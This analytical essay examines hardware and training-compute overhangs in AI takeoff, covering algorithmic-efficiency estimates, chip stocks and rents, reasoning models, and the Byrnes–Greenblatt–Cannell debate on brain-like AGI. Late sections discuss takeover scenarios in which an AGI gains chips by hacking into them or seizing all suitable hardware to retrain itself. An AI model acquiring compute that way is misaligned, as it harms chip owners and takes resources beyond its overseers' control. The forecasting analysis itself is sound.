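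*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a toy model with an extreme form of compute dependence. Better algorithms raise an AI's capabilities only until their quality, A, catches up with the training compute, T. Capabilities then stay at T² until someone adds chips. If real algorithms worked this way, a million copies of an AGI researcher with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of useful improvements. After a long build-up of hardware, however, T would already be far above A, leaving a lot of room for new ideas to raise capabilities immediately.

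### How fast do methods improve in an ordinary year?

The yearly rate of algorithmic progress matters after a breakthrough, when engineers start reducing the compute that the first version needs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports two of the standard estimates: the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet halved every 9 months, and the compute needed for a language model to reach a fixed level in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. Newer studies of language models give higher rates, with very wide ranges.

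Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into one capability score and related it to training compute, F:

score = k × log F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation comes in several sizes trained in the same way. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This factor depends heavily on which generation is used to estimate k. It is about 4 with Llama 2 and about 20 with Llama 3.1, and they can't explain the difference. They also assume that the saving is the same at every scale, which conflicts with Gundlach's results.

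Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of a benchmark index, he found the least compute any model had used to reach it so far and drew a line through those points over time. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median and about 60-fold in a weighted average. Rates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, which one commenter took as proof that the method is unreliable. The commenter suspected that two inefficient models had distorted the result, but when Scher removed them, the median was still 16-fold and the weighted average was 44-fold. When asked to forecast the next year's fall at one level, the same commenter gave about 13-fold, which is close to Scher's median.

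Scher's figure measures progress in catching up to models that already exist. Later developers can save compute by training a small model on the output of a larger one, but only after someone has trained the larger one. This kind of progress therefore can't produce the first AGI and can only reduce the compute needed for later versions.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Epoch AI's Anson Ho reviews these studies and guesses that efficiency has risen about tenfold a year. He doubts that better algorithms explain most of the gain. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which is almost six years older, yet the two have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks much of the gain came from better training data. In one early example, a model trained to imitate a larger one kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

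| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Image recognition at a fixed score | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined score on 38 tests | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher | Catching up with earlier models | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

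*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) gives a much lower estimate, that methods which spread through the industry made training only 7.5 times more efficient over the period it studied, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. But some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, so a group with good private methods could be well ahead of what the public record suggests.

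The cost of running AI models has also fallen. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a study of the price of reaching a given benchmark score, which attributes a fall of about 1.3-fold a year to cheaper hardware and 3-fold a year to better methods. The earlier example, in which the first version takes about five years to become efficient, assumed the same 3-fold rate.

### Do first versions start close to the limit?

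In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes argues that popular estimates greatly exaggerate how much learning algorithms have improved. He accepts that the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule were important, but says all other changes to the core algorithm since 2018 probably add up to less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. He attributes the rest of the measured progress to better data, adapting software to new chips, and larger training runs, which make the Transformer's old advantage look like a series of new discoveries.

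Dario Amodei of Anthropic had guessed at a rate of about fourfold a year, but Byrnes suspects he counted some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, finds that they spend too long exchanging data, and restores their efficiency with better programming. Amodei might count the programming as algorithmic progress, even though it only gave the company the full benefit of the chips it bought. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it than he does.

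As a check, he looks at nanochat, a recent program that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes offers a rough breakdown of this 600-fold fall:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (tuning to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

Byrnes is interested in what this means for takeoff. Researchers who try a new approach to machine learning may soon get close to the best it can do, or there may be thousands of person-years of improvements left that would together make it orders of magnitude more efficient. If the first is true, an AGI built on a new idea would become efficient quickly, and the chips already installed could run many copies almost from the start. Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports the first possibility, though he calls it weak evidence.

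Byrnes's own breakdown supports him less than he suggests. Excluding hardware improvements, reaching GPT-2's level of ability became 100 times cheaper in seven years, or 12.5 times cheaper if better data is also excluded. Byrnes leaves data out because he expects a different, more brain-like kind of AI that wouldn't depend on it. AlexNet is a harder case for him because the 44-fold saving came on a fixed set of training images, so better data can't explain it. If the computation needed to run an AGI fell in the same way, the chips could at first run only a tenth to a fortieth as many copies as they eventually could. That would matter a great deal if the eventual number were 100, but very little if it were 10 million.

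### When nothing worked before

In each of these cases, the new method replaced something that already worked. In 1951, Alan Turing published a program that could play a full game of chess, and neural networks were reading handwritten digits more than twenty years before AlexNet. A compute-equivalent gain can only be calculated when there is such a predecessor. If no amount of compute would turn today's methods into an AGI, the missing idea has no finite gain, and we can't use averages over past advances to estimate how likely such an idea is.

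Even where a predecessor exists, the measured improvement can depend on the choice of baseline. Gundlach's group describes a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models whose efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. This is because every model in the series gives the same twofold saving over an ordinary Transformer. Extrapolating to AGI requires deciding which existing system counts as its predecessor, and researchers don't agree on that.

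If AGI develops from language models, chess and image recognition are reasonable guides, and they suggest that better algorithms would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10 to 1,000 over about a decade. If AGI comes from another line of research, AlexNet and the Transformer still show that a small team can make a major discovery with modest hardware. But both teams worked on problems that many others were already trying to solve, and rivals could see the improvement immediately on public tests. A team whose early versions of an AGI failed every such test would attract much less attention and might also find it harder to tell whether it was making progress.

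## Has the scaling of language models removed the overhang?

Scaling has used up much of the training overhang, because developers already use a large share of their available chips for language models. But it has enlarged the hardware overhang, since the chips companies bought for language models could also run copies of whatever replaces those models. This distinction matters when assessing arguments like the one made by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that building AGI early would leave less of an overhang.

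### How much larger could a training run suddenly become?

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The world's stock of AI chips has grown more slowly, so the largest runs have taken a rising share of it. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, a post about the limits of scaling, splits the expected growth of the largest runs over three years into three factors:

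yearly growth = 1.35 (better chips) × 1.65 (more chips) × 1.5 (larger share in one run) ≈ 3.3

Only the factor of 1.5 draws on the training overhang. When that runs out, growth drops to about 2.2-fold a year.

The largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table shows how much larger a run could have been if the chips had worked on it for 90 days at 40% of full speed.

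| Chips in the run | H100-equivalents | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One very large data centre | 700,000 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 4 times |
| All of OpenAI's, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 5 × 10²⁷ | 11 times |
| All of the five leading developers', end of 2025 | 6.1 million | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | 38 times |
| All AI chips running, end of 2025 | 16 million | 5 × 10²⁸ | 100 times |

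The data centre in the top row is Amazon's at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Every other row requires training across several sites, which is less efficient, and the bottom two also require rivals to cooperate. One company could therefore have made the biggest run about ten times as large at short notice, but only by cutting off its customers and stopping its other research.

By this rough count, the training overhang at the end of 2025 was at most two orders of magnitude, about what Davidson expected for 2030. The stock of chips has since more than doubled, but the overhang in late 2026 is less certain because developers rarely publish their training compute, and one of them may have finished a much larger run than Grok 4's.

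The bottom row is large because most AI chips weren't being used by the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI used 10–15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. Epoch AI's later estimates for the five (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI) add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38% of the total if 16 million were running, or just over half if 12 million were. Other chips were used to select posts and advertisements for social media, generate images, or run models from smaller developers.

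Laboratories have to pay for those chips, and the leading laboratories are doing so. OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. The total has recently grown only 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate the two companies would reach 80% in a little over three years. For their compute to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year.

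### From slack to shortage

In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026), the technology writer Steve Newman compares the start of the AI boom with the arrival of the web, which spread quickly because people already had computers, modems and telephone lines. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to new designs. Huge amounts of text were available digitally, and most office work had moved onto computers. Newman calls all of this an overhang, which is broader than a training overhang because it includes factories that could make AI chips as well as existing chips.

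He thinks this slack is running out. Software engineers often have several AI agents working at once, and each can run for hours on a single request. Suppliers, especially Anthropic, have responded by tightening usage limits. He cites forecasts that AI will use most of the world's advanced chipmaking capacity by 2030. One analyst expects AI to use more than half of the capacity for making DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027.

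Other evidence supports him on memory. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 finding that memory makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components. Martin Alderson, who writes about software, reports that a common type of computer memory rose in price from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. He expects relief only when many new factories open in 2028.

Chip rental prices are harder to interpret. The H100 went on sale in 2022 and should lose value as better chips appear, but Newman wrote in May that its rental price had begun to rise sharply after a long decline. Two news reports based on the same data put the increase between January and October at 35% (Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*) and 54% (*ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026)). The second adds that the price first fell to about 23% below its January level and didn't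 start rising sharply until May.

The H100 has not become more expensive to rent since September. It rented for $3.28 an hour on 7 September (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*) and $2.95 on 28 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*). That difference may not be meaningful, because different measures of the rental price can vary by more than that in a single week. For one week of October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median of $3.53 in advertisements. But the H200 rose from $4.56 to $6.88 between the same two dates in September and November. The H200 does arithmetic no faster than the H100, but it has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB, and customers now pay more than twice as much to rent it.

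Large technology companies also have less room to increase their spending on AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft made $230 billion in capital investments, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Only Microsoft still covers its investments with the cash its business brings in. Analysts expect the five companies to invest well over $1 trillion in 2027. When AI was a small part of their budgets, these companies could suddenly spend ten times as much on it, but they can't do so at this scale.

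Building larger clusters also takes time. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory can rent $30 million worth of chips almost at once, but needs about six months to buy up to $1 billion worth. A new data centre takes one to two years, and a new chip factory four to five. Every tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year, and investors want to see results from one stage before they pay for the next. Epoch AI therefore expected a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035, rather than in 2030 as a simple extrapolation suggested.

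Spending hasn't yet slowed as that forecast suggests. The forecast assumed a trend of 2.2-fold yearly growth in OpenAI's compute, but OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The waiting times are better evidence against a sudden jump than against rapid growth, which a company can sustain by ordering chips years ahead. But it can't get ten times as many chips within a few months of learning that it needs them.

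*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that training clusters will become about 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028, partly because developers keep spending more on each one. If spending per cluster then stops rising, growth will come only from cheaper chips, at about 1.4-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase will take until about 2050. A commenter expected 1.56-fold a year because factories would keep expanding and chip designers would have to accept lower profits. At either rate, progress with known methods would slow sharply unless AI had become valuable enough to pay for much larger clusters.

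### Why a late idea would find more chips

A shortage of chips for today's models doesn't reduce the number that a new method could use. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth has since slowed a little. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Because recent sales make up most of the total capacity, it now doubles about every nine months too. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

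Newman says that capacity has increased a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. This doesn't fit the seven-month doubling time he also cites, which gives a factor of about 170 over the 52 months to May 2026. The most likely explanation is that the count starts too low. Epoch AI's sales records begin in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2023 or 2024 for other designers, so a running total based on them leaves out older chips.

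Even the smaller factor matters greatly to Shulman and Sandberg's argument, because a program completed in May 2026 could run on 170 times as much AI computing power as the same program completed in January 2022. At the current rate, each further year of delay multiplies the number of copies that could run by about 2.5. At the slow rate assumed earlier, a doubling every 2.5 years, each year multiplied it by only 1.3.

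The stock would keep growing for a while even if the boom ended. If it has grown 2.6-fold in a year, chips sold during that year make up 62% of it (1.6 / 2.6), so selling the same amount the next year would enlarge it by 62%. Old chips also stay useful for longer than their owners expected. Nvidia's six-year-old A100 costs more to rent than it did in January, and its V100, which is almost ten, can still run some medium-sized language models.

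A new algorithm might not benefit fully from the newest chips, however. Nvidia's Blackwell generation provides about 73% of the world's capacity for running AI agents but only 50% of its arithmetic capacity, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. The difference comes from memory, fast connections and low-precision arithmetic, which suit language models that work on long tasks. An algorithm with different needs might benefit only from the slower growth in arithmetic capacity.

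### When could a new method outbid present uses?

Most AI chips are already in use today, though nobody knows exactly how heavily. In the simplest version of the overhang story, they are more or less idle when the new program arrives. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. They could generate about 20 billion tokens a second for short requests, but only 500 million if each request included 128,000 tokens of text, as an agent's might. Demand was probably between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The chips could therefore have met demand with capacity to spare if all the requests were short, but perhaps not if they were as long as an agent's.

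By rough measures, demand for computing grows about tenfold a year and capacity grows 3.4-fold. At those rates, the fivefold margin for short requests at the upper estimate of demand would last about eighteen months. After that, people would have to give up some existing uses of computing before anyone could run a new program at scale.

An owner gains by switching chips to the new program if an hour of a copy's work is worth more than the rent of the chips it occupies:

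v > h × p

Here v is the value of the hour's work, h is the number of H100s that one copy needs and p is the hourly rent of an H100. With v at $64, the professional's wage from the earlier comparison, and p at $2.95, a copy can outbid present users if it needs fewer than 22 H100s, or about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Byrnes's and Carlsmith's estimates of what a human-level program needs are well below this limit, but the 2023 Metaculus median, equal to 300 H100s, is well above it. If engineers cut the requirement threefold a year, a program that first needed 300 H100s would become competitive for ordinary professional work in about two and a half years, although some users would pay for it sooner.

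But rents rise when a buyer wants a large share of the chips, because present users give up their least valuable work first. How fast they rise depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which measures how strongly users respond to price. If e is 1, a 1% increase in rent reduces their use by about 1%. To take a share s of the chips, a buyer has to raise the rent by a factor of:

(1 − s)^(−1/e)

No one has measured e for AI chips, so the table gives the results for two values.

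| Share of chips taken | Rent if e = 1 | Most H100s a copy can need | Rent if e = 0.5 | Most H100s a copy can need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.28 | 20 | $3.64 | 18 |
| 50% | $5.90 | 11 | $11.80 | 5 |
| 90% | $29.50 | 2 | $295 | 0.2 |

A program that runs on one H100 could take half the world's chips in either case. But with the less responsive users, it could take 90% only if its work was worth far more than a professional's, and the value of that work would fall as millions of copies competed for the same jobs. A program that needs 20 H100s could get about a tenth of the chips at first and would have to become more efficient before it got many more.

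Current revenue gives another estimate of how high the bar is. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI was earning more than $40 billion a year by August 2026. If its computing power has kept quadrupling each year and half of it serves customers, as in 2025, OpenAI earns about $2 per hour from each H100-equivalent it uses for inference. A program that did $64 worth of work an hour on one chip would bring in some thirty times as much, giving OpenAI a strong reason to switch.

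OpenAI could start running a new program on its research chips the same day, before taking any from its customers. About half of its compute in 2025 went into research and development, or roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year. An outsider would find it much harder to get chips, because the rents above are for chips on the open market and large developers have already reserved much of the supply for years ahead. An outsider with a valuable program would probably sell it to one of those developers, or raise money and wait for contracts to end.

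The hardware overhang is less dangerous while chips are scarce and would become more dangerous if the market crashed. Some of the companies that rent out chips are deep in debt. If revenue from language models fell short of their expectations, they would still have the chips and would accept almost any rent that covered the electricity. A new method discovered during such a slump would come closest to the old picture of the overhang, in which machines sit idle until someone finds the right program.

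### Did reasoning models cause a jump?

Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, are the closest thing to a recent test. Developers applied a new kind of training to models and chips they already had. If having the chips already in place makes progress sudden, some sign of it should appear in the general record of AI progress.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best available record of AI capabilities because it combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to the technology news site Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch AI's analysis of the index found that the best score rose by about 8.2 points a year until early 2024 and by about 15.5 points a year afterwards. Two straight lines that meet at that point fit the data well, so progress sped up without a sudden jump in the score.

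An extra 7.3 points a year over the two and a half years from early 2024 to September 2026 adds up to about 18 points, or a little over two years of progress at the old rate. This gain was gradual and far smaller than the jumps of ten years' progress that AI Impacts looked for in chess.

The pace has held up since. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-5 scored close to 152 in August 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 166 thirteen months later, or roughly 13 points a year. This counts against a concern that *Slowdown After 2028* raised, that reasoning training mostly draws out abilities a model already has. In one experiment, models without the training caught up with the trained ones when both had many attempts at each problem, between 8 and 400 depending on the test. The gains from reasoning training might therefore have run out quickly. The index shows no sign that they have,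 but it can't separate reasoning from other improvements.

The analysis also cannot show that reasoning caused the change of pace. The steeper line begins some months before o1 appeared, and developers were also spending more on compute. The date of the break is an estimate, and fitting two joined lines to a few dozen scores could hide a small jump.

The way developers adopted the method suggests why there was no large one. Reasoning training at first cost very little compared with the main training run, so it had a training overhang. Developers could have made it many times larger with chips they already had, and over the next year or so they did. By late 2025, Transformer reported, the cost was becoming comparable to that of the main run, and researchers at Epoch AI expected its growth to slow within about a year. A new method can thus bring back a training overhang that scaling had removed,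 but in this case developers used it up gradually, in a series of models that people could buy and test.

The chip market also reacted slowly. H100 rental prices kept falling after o1 came out and didn't rise until the spring of 2026, about a year and a half after the discovery. They rose because customers had found uses for the models, and the use of agents was growing rapidly.

Reasoning is only a partial test, though, because it reduced the number of copies that the same chips could run. It also improved a product that hundreds of millions of people already used, and rivals could reproduce it within months. A method that needed much less compute than language models and had no useful earlier version would neither reduce the number of copies nor improve an existing product.

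## Could another kind of AI still arrive suddenly on today's chips?

Steven Byrnes expects the decisive advance in AI to come from a method other than language models, which he calls brain-like AGI. He expects it to run on a handful of chips and attract little attention until shortly before it overtakes people. Others have proposed copying a human brain into software or building AI from explicit logical rules. Whether any of these could arrive suddenly depends on what is holding it up, because a surplus of chips builds up only while a project is waiting for something else.

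### A learning algorithm that nobody has found

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes describes the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and acquires its abilities through experience. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers do. If one of them were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into a simulation that sees, talks, does science and runs companies, but so far they have only made toy simulations. Byrnes concludes that a learning algorithm with all these abilities exists and that nobody has found it yet.

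He also thinks it must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit in the genome and evolution changed little between chimpanzees and people. People with this same brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with survival on the African savannah. Byrnes contrasts this with how developers teach a language model a new job, by collecting examples or building a training environment. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within a few hours without that preparation.

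The cortex proves that such learning is physically possible, but the algorithm may already have been found. One commenter on the essay cited Beren Millidge, who knows both neuroscience and machine learning and has written that current models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same commenter pointed out that several newer network designs match the Transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that scale matters more than design. That is weaker evidence, because researchers train all these networks in much the same way and the networks could share a weakness. A short set of instructions can also take a long time to decipher. Biologists have had the human genome for over twenty years and still can't work out from it how a brain learns.

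### Ten chips for three weeks

Byrnes, who thinks one gaming PC could probably run an AGI, guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that a gaming card could also train one from scratch. He expects this to need a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new system would take about 2 × 10²².

In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and to finish a training run in a couple of weeks. The figures roughly agree:

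2 × 10²² FLOP / (10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or 23 days

At $2.95 an hour for each chip, that costs about $16,000. An RTX 4090 gaming card would need more than seven years for the same run, while Byrnes suggests "many months", so his two statements differ by about a factor of ten. Either way, the cost would be trivial for a company and affordable for many individuals.

If training takes so little compute, most of the hardware overhang would come from other people's chips rather than the training cluster. By the formula used earlier, a cluster that has just trained a large language model can run over a million copies of it. Ten H100s could run only 100 copies of Byrnes's AGI at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, and only 8 if each copy needs 100 GB of memory to itself. Byrnes thinks the world already has enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-speed AGIs, which is close to the earlier figure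 of 160 million for the chips running at the end of 2025 (or 13 million if memory is the limit).

The training overhang would also be very large. One company could have made the largest language-model training run perhaps ten times bigger at short notice. A group that had trained an AGI on ten H100s would be using less than a hundred-thousandth of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Nobody knows how much, if anything, a brain-like system would gain from a larger training run, but the developer could find out without waiting for a new data centre.

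### Superintelligence within two years, without self-improvement

Byrnes estimates that researchers will need between 0 and 30 person-years of work to get from a system that seems irrelevant to AGI to superintelligence. By superintelligence he means an AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. The scenario *AI 2027*, which assumes that AGI grows out of language models, has millions of person-years of research between similar points. Byrnes expects the gap to last two years at most, which is enough time for fifteen people to do 30 person-years of work, and he doesn't rule out that a single training run will cross it within a week.

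Byrnes's main reason is that language models learn by imitating what people have written, while a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself from the beginning. He gives the example of deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created one. Imitation makes a language model useful early, but he expects it to run out near the limit of what people know. A brain-like system would do nothing impressive for a long time, and the flaws that kept it from superintelligence would also keep it from useful work. Once it could reach human level on its own, the same process would carry it further. He compares it with AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it far stronger takes little more.

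None of this requires the AI to improve its own code. In Bostrom's formula, the rate of progress is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Forecasters who expect language models to become superintelligent usually predict a fast takeoff because AIs take over the research, which hugely increases optimization power. Byrnes predicts one because recalcitrance is low, even with the same few human researchers working throughout. He disagrees with Yudkowsky on this point, arguing that by the time an AI can do excellent AI research, it will be just as good at everything else, so the dangerous part will already have happened. Self-improvement could still speed up the end of an already short takeoff.

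He doesn't expect anyone to sell the system beforehand. The developers wouldn't need revenue to buy chips, and an engineer who could spend a month preparing a product could spend it making the system much better instead. So no data centre chips would be running an earlier version, and the system's arrival would have the largest effect the hardware overhang allows.

Byrnes describes such chips as part of the world's "free energy", meaning opportunities that a capable AI could exploit and nobody has used up. A chip counts if nobody has secured it, hacked into it or bid up its rental price. Christiano has suggested that well-behaved AIs could use up these opportunities first. Byrnes replies that merely competent AIs would still leave opportunities for a far more capable one, which could outbid them for the same chips. The earlier figures for chip rents support him if his estimate of running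 cost is right. Copies that each needed a tenth of an H100 and did $64 worth of work an hour could afford to rent 90% of the world's chips, even if current users barely cut back as rents rose. But the price of the copies' work would fall as they multiplied, so they might stop well short of that.

### Would someone have found it already?

Thousands of people are looking for a far better method and have not found one, which is a reason to doubt that one exists. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a large potential profit, and offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat from 2025. These are poor comparisons, because few people were searching for a better suitcase and none of these inventions was worth nearly as much as AGI would be. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, is a better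 one. A proof would earn a million dollars and lasting fame, good mathematicians have looked for one for generations, and for all anyone knows it is short. This example shows that a lot of effort can fail to find an idea, but it isn't evidence that a far better method for AI exists. Byrnes relies on the cortex as evidence for that.

Language models might also become superintelligent first. Byrnes doesn't believe they ever will, however much more they are trained, but he doesn't argue for this in the essay and says we'll probably find out quite soon. His evidence that they weren't yet AGI in mid-2025 was that none could start a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. Since then, the best models have kept improving about as fast as before on Epoch AI's capability index. This doesn't support his view, but it doesn't refute it either, because he expects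 the models to become impressive and still fall short of superintelligence.

Language models might discover the new method themselves. Byrnes expects them to help only as other research tools do, like a search engine or a programming library. He isn't sure whether this matters, since he is concerned with what happens after the discovery. It matters a good deal for the hardware overhang, because models able to discover what neuroscientists have failed to find for decades would already be doing much of the world's other research. Their owners would be using nearly every chip, at high rents, and the new method would replace something almost as capable. By the earlier calculation, replacing copies that do 80% as much work raises total output by only a quarter.

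### What would slow it down afterwards?

Christiano's objection to sudden arrivals applies here too. More chips, higher speed and extra copies are easy ways to make a system more useful, so developers should use them before it reaches human level, to make up for whatever it still lacks. Byrnes answers that easy improvements can't explain a slow takeoff, because a slow takeoff requires something to be hard. He says a gradualist must name an obstacle that lets the method do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and Byrnes can't think of one. He adds that if researchers got stuck on a detail, they could turn to some 100,000 neuroscience papers that would suddenly make sense, which he calls a "neuroscience overhang".

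In a long comment on the essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research names efficiency as an obstacle. He expects the first useful version to beat people at various narrower tasks but to need about 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. Researchers would then spend years closing that gap. Someone in the same discussion put a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so this first version would take about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, not far below the largest run that Epoch AI has estimated for a language model. Greenblatt also expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

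He also doubts that a simple idea can be developed quickly. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a language model, yet getting from that core to current models took many years of research. Byrnes replies in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that much of this work went into data and large clusters, which a brain-like system wouldn't depend on. Cheap training would also let researchers run many more experiments in the same time. The second point seems right, because a team that can repeat its whole training run every three weeks learns faster than one that can afford only one large run a year.

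Go is a less friendly example for Byrnes than he suggests. Programs took many years to pass from the level of weak human players to that of the best. For AlphaZero, Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to one far beyond any human takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. For AI in general he expects slower returns, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase. The same climb, from 2 to 7.5 standard deviations above the median player, would then take:

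10^(5.5 / 1.2) ≈ 38,000 times as much compute

If the skilled version needed ten H100s, the superhuman one would need 380,000 for the same length of time, about half the capacity of the largest data centre counted earlier. Greenblatt notes that developers could scale up quickly if the data centres built for language models were still there. So even on his slower estimate, existing chips could be enough to reach the superhuman version, provided that the method initially needs as little computing power as Byrnes thinks.

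Another commenter asked why the cortex should contain one trick rather than, say, twenty, each hard to find. Evolution works by small steps, the commenter argued, so each trick must have been useful when it first appeared, and an AI with half of them should be a mediocre AGI. Someone replied that engineers don't have to follow evolution's order. Steam engines developed gradually from cruder machines, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

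Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years depends heavily on where he starts counting, which is when the new method does something impressive that language models can't do. As language models improve, that moment comes later and less work remains after it, even if the new method develops no faster. His estimate is therefore consistent with a long period of visible progress through abilities that language models already have. Customers and investors might ignore that progress, but a researcher who tested how much a small system could learn from very little data might see what was coming.

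The two sides disagree much more about warning than about the number of copies. Even if Greenblatt's inefficient first version also needed 1,000 times as much compute to run, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the chips running at the end of 2025 could support 160,000 copies. That is a large hardware overhang, but it would follow a big training run at a well-known company, and the number of copies would grow over years as engineers made the program more efficient.

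### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on graphics programming and neural networks, rejects the idea of a sudden leap for a different reason. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he argues that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain running a general learning method, and that AI researchers had largely rediscovered this method by the 1990s and then just needed enough compute. He expected AGI to need about as much training as GPT-4, and superintelligence to need far more.

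His follow-up, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), estimates the training compute for human-level AGI at 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 50 to 5,000 times Byrnes's figure. Both estimates start from about 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second. Cannell multiplies by 100, because the brain's connections are sparse and chips are built for dense arithmetic, and he allows for how slowly chips read memory. He doubts that any undiscovered method is many orders of magnitude better, because evolution found similar solutions in several separate lineages. Programmers also usually exhaust what a new machine can do within a few years, and even the best code could not run a modern game engine on a 1970s Atari console. He also points out that AlphaZero needed 5,000 specialised chips and far more games than any person plays in a lifetime, so it learned no more efficiently than people do.

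Cannell then calculated how fast an AGI could retrain itself if it seized every suitable chip in the world. In 2023 he counted fewer than a million, which could do about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. If reaching human level took 10²⁶ FLOP and the next level took ten times as much, that next step would take more than a week. The 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could do 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP a day, so the same step would take about 17 hours. Cannell expected growth to change his numbers, but argued that each year without an intelligence explosion also leaves people and their existing AIs better able to compete. He also thought it unlikely that one AI could get most of the chips and train efficiently across them. Those obstacles remain, but the chip shortage he relied on is gone.

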